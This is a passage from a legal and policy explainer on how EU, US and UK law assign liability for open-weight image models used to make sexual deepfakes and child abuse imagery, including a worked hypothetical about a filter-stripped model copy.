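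Campaigners disagree about how far responsibility should extend. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the ban but wanted it designed carefully so that it wouldn't cover legitimate uses. Köver reports that the group also worries that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies.

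Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that lead people to nudifier apps. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That count is broad, since only eight of the 50 had manipulated pictures online at the time, while 22 appeared on gateway pages that put a link to an AI tool next to their biography or portrait. Those pages don't supply an AI system, so stricter duties on model developers wouldn't remove them.

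### Who will enforce the ban?

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudifier apps from spreading. These are sensible places to start because casual users mostly find such apps through app stores and search engines. The list doesn't include Hugging Face or Civitai, where people download models and add-ons.

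The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. A fine that size would hurt the business, but an anonymous uploader outside the EU has little reason to worry about being fined.

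The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Developers would benefit most from worked examples that cover filters, add-ons and bare weights. Until the Commission adopts a final version, a cautious developer should assume its separate filter will be missing and check what the weights produce without it.

To check whether a model can make child abuse images, a tester has to try to make them, and may commit a crime if the attempt succeeds. The ban's recitals allow for testing a system's compliance, but only where national law already gives the tester a defence. A developer in one EU country might therefore be able to run a test that would be legally risky for a developer in another.

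### The United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Like OpenAI a year later, it focused on marginal risk.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. The law does not exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy.

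SB 53 doesn't state whether a developer must assess the model with its refusals removed, so each developer can choose its own method and describe it. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published weights and cited only refusal rates as proof of safety, while knowing that anyone could remove the refusals, might break that rule. The case for a violation would be strongest if the developer had tested a copy without refusals and not disclosed a bad result.

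SB 53 is unlikely to apply to people who remove a model's refusals. It covers someone who modifies a model only if they use enough computing power to count as a frontier developer, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also concern large frontier developers, so hobbyists who publish uncensored copies are not their main target.

For sexual deepfakes, the main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of someone without consent, including a realistic fake. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British rules now also require platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. These rules apply equally whether the picture came from a model with filters, one whose filters were removed, or no AI at all.

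### The United Kingdom

British law has long treated a realistic computer-made image of child abuse much like a photograph, so anyone who generates one commits an offence. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator "made or adapted" to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison.

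That wording concerns what someone built or changed the tool to do, so it would cover an add-on trained on abuse images even if its maker never used it. It would not normally cover a general image model with a weak filter. If someone removes every safeguard from a model, it is less clear whether the wording applies, because they may have adapted the model for all kinds of adult pictures. Prosecutors would need evidence that child abuse images were part of the purpose, such as the uploader's own description.

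In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations, including AI developers and child-protection groups, test models for this material without breaking the law. Such testing is especially useful for open-weight models, because their developers have to find any weakness before release.

### One picture and three people

Suppose a French company releases an image model that anyone can download, with a filter in the same repository. A stranger uploads a copy without the filter. A man in another country uses that copy at home to make a nude picture of a former colleague and posts it online.

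The man is the easiest to hold responsible, though not under the AI Act. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). If he sold such pictures, the ban on use would probably apply to him. Otherwise, the colleague has to rely on criminal law and her rights to privacy and her own image. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such deepfakes, where sharing is likely to cause serious harm, by June 2027. In the United States, the federal offence would be posting the picture. In the United Kingdom, he could commit an offence before posting anything, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers creating a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent.

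The stranger is the hardest to hold liable. If the upload advertised nude pictures of real people and came with working software, its purpose would be clear, and a commercial uploader would break the EU ban. If the description only said "no filter", the stranger could argue, like the hobbyist, that there was no commercial activity and that a file of weights is not a system. The British offence concerns child abuse images, so it wouldn't apply to a tool for making pictures of adults. In the United States, a prosecutor relying on the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have to connect the stranger to the man's publication, which is difficult if the two never had contact.

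The company's position in the EU depends on what the model does without its filter. If the weights readily produce nude pictures of real people, the company probably broke the ban on the day of release, whether the stranger uploaded a copy or not. If the company had removed nudity from the training data, trained the model against such requests and tested the result, it would have a good defence. The man would then have needed an add-on, and a court would have to decide whether the add-on was a significant modification.

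SB 53 wouldn't help the colleague sue the company in the United States, because a deepfake isn't a catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence or defective products. American courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone else has substantially altered the product, though some make an exception for alterations the manufacturer could have foreseen. A company can easily foresee that someone will delete an image model's filter, but courts haven't settled whether downloadable weights count as a product.
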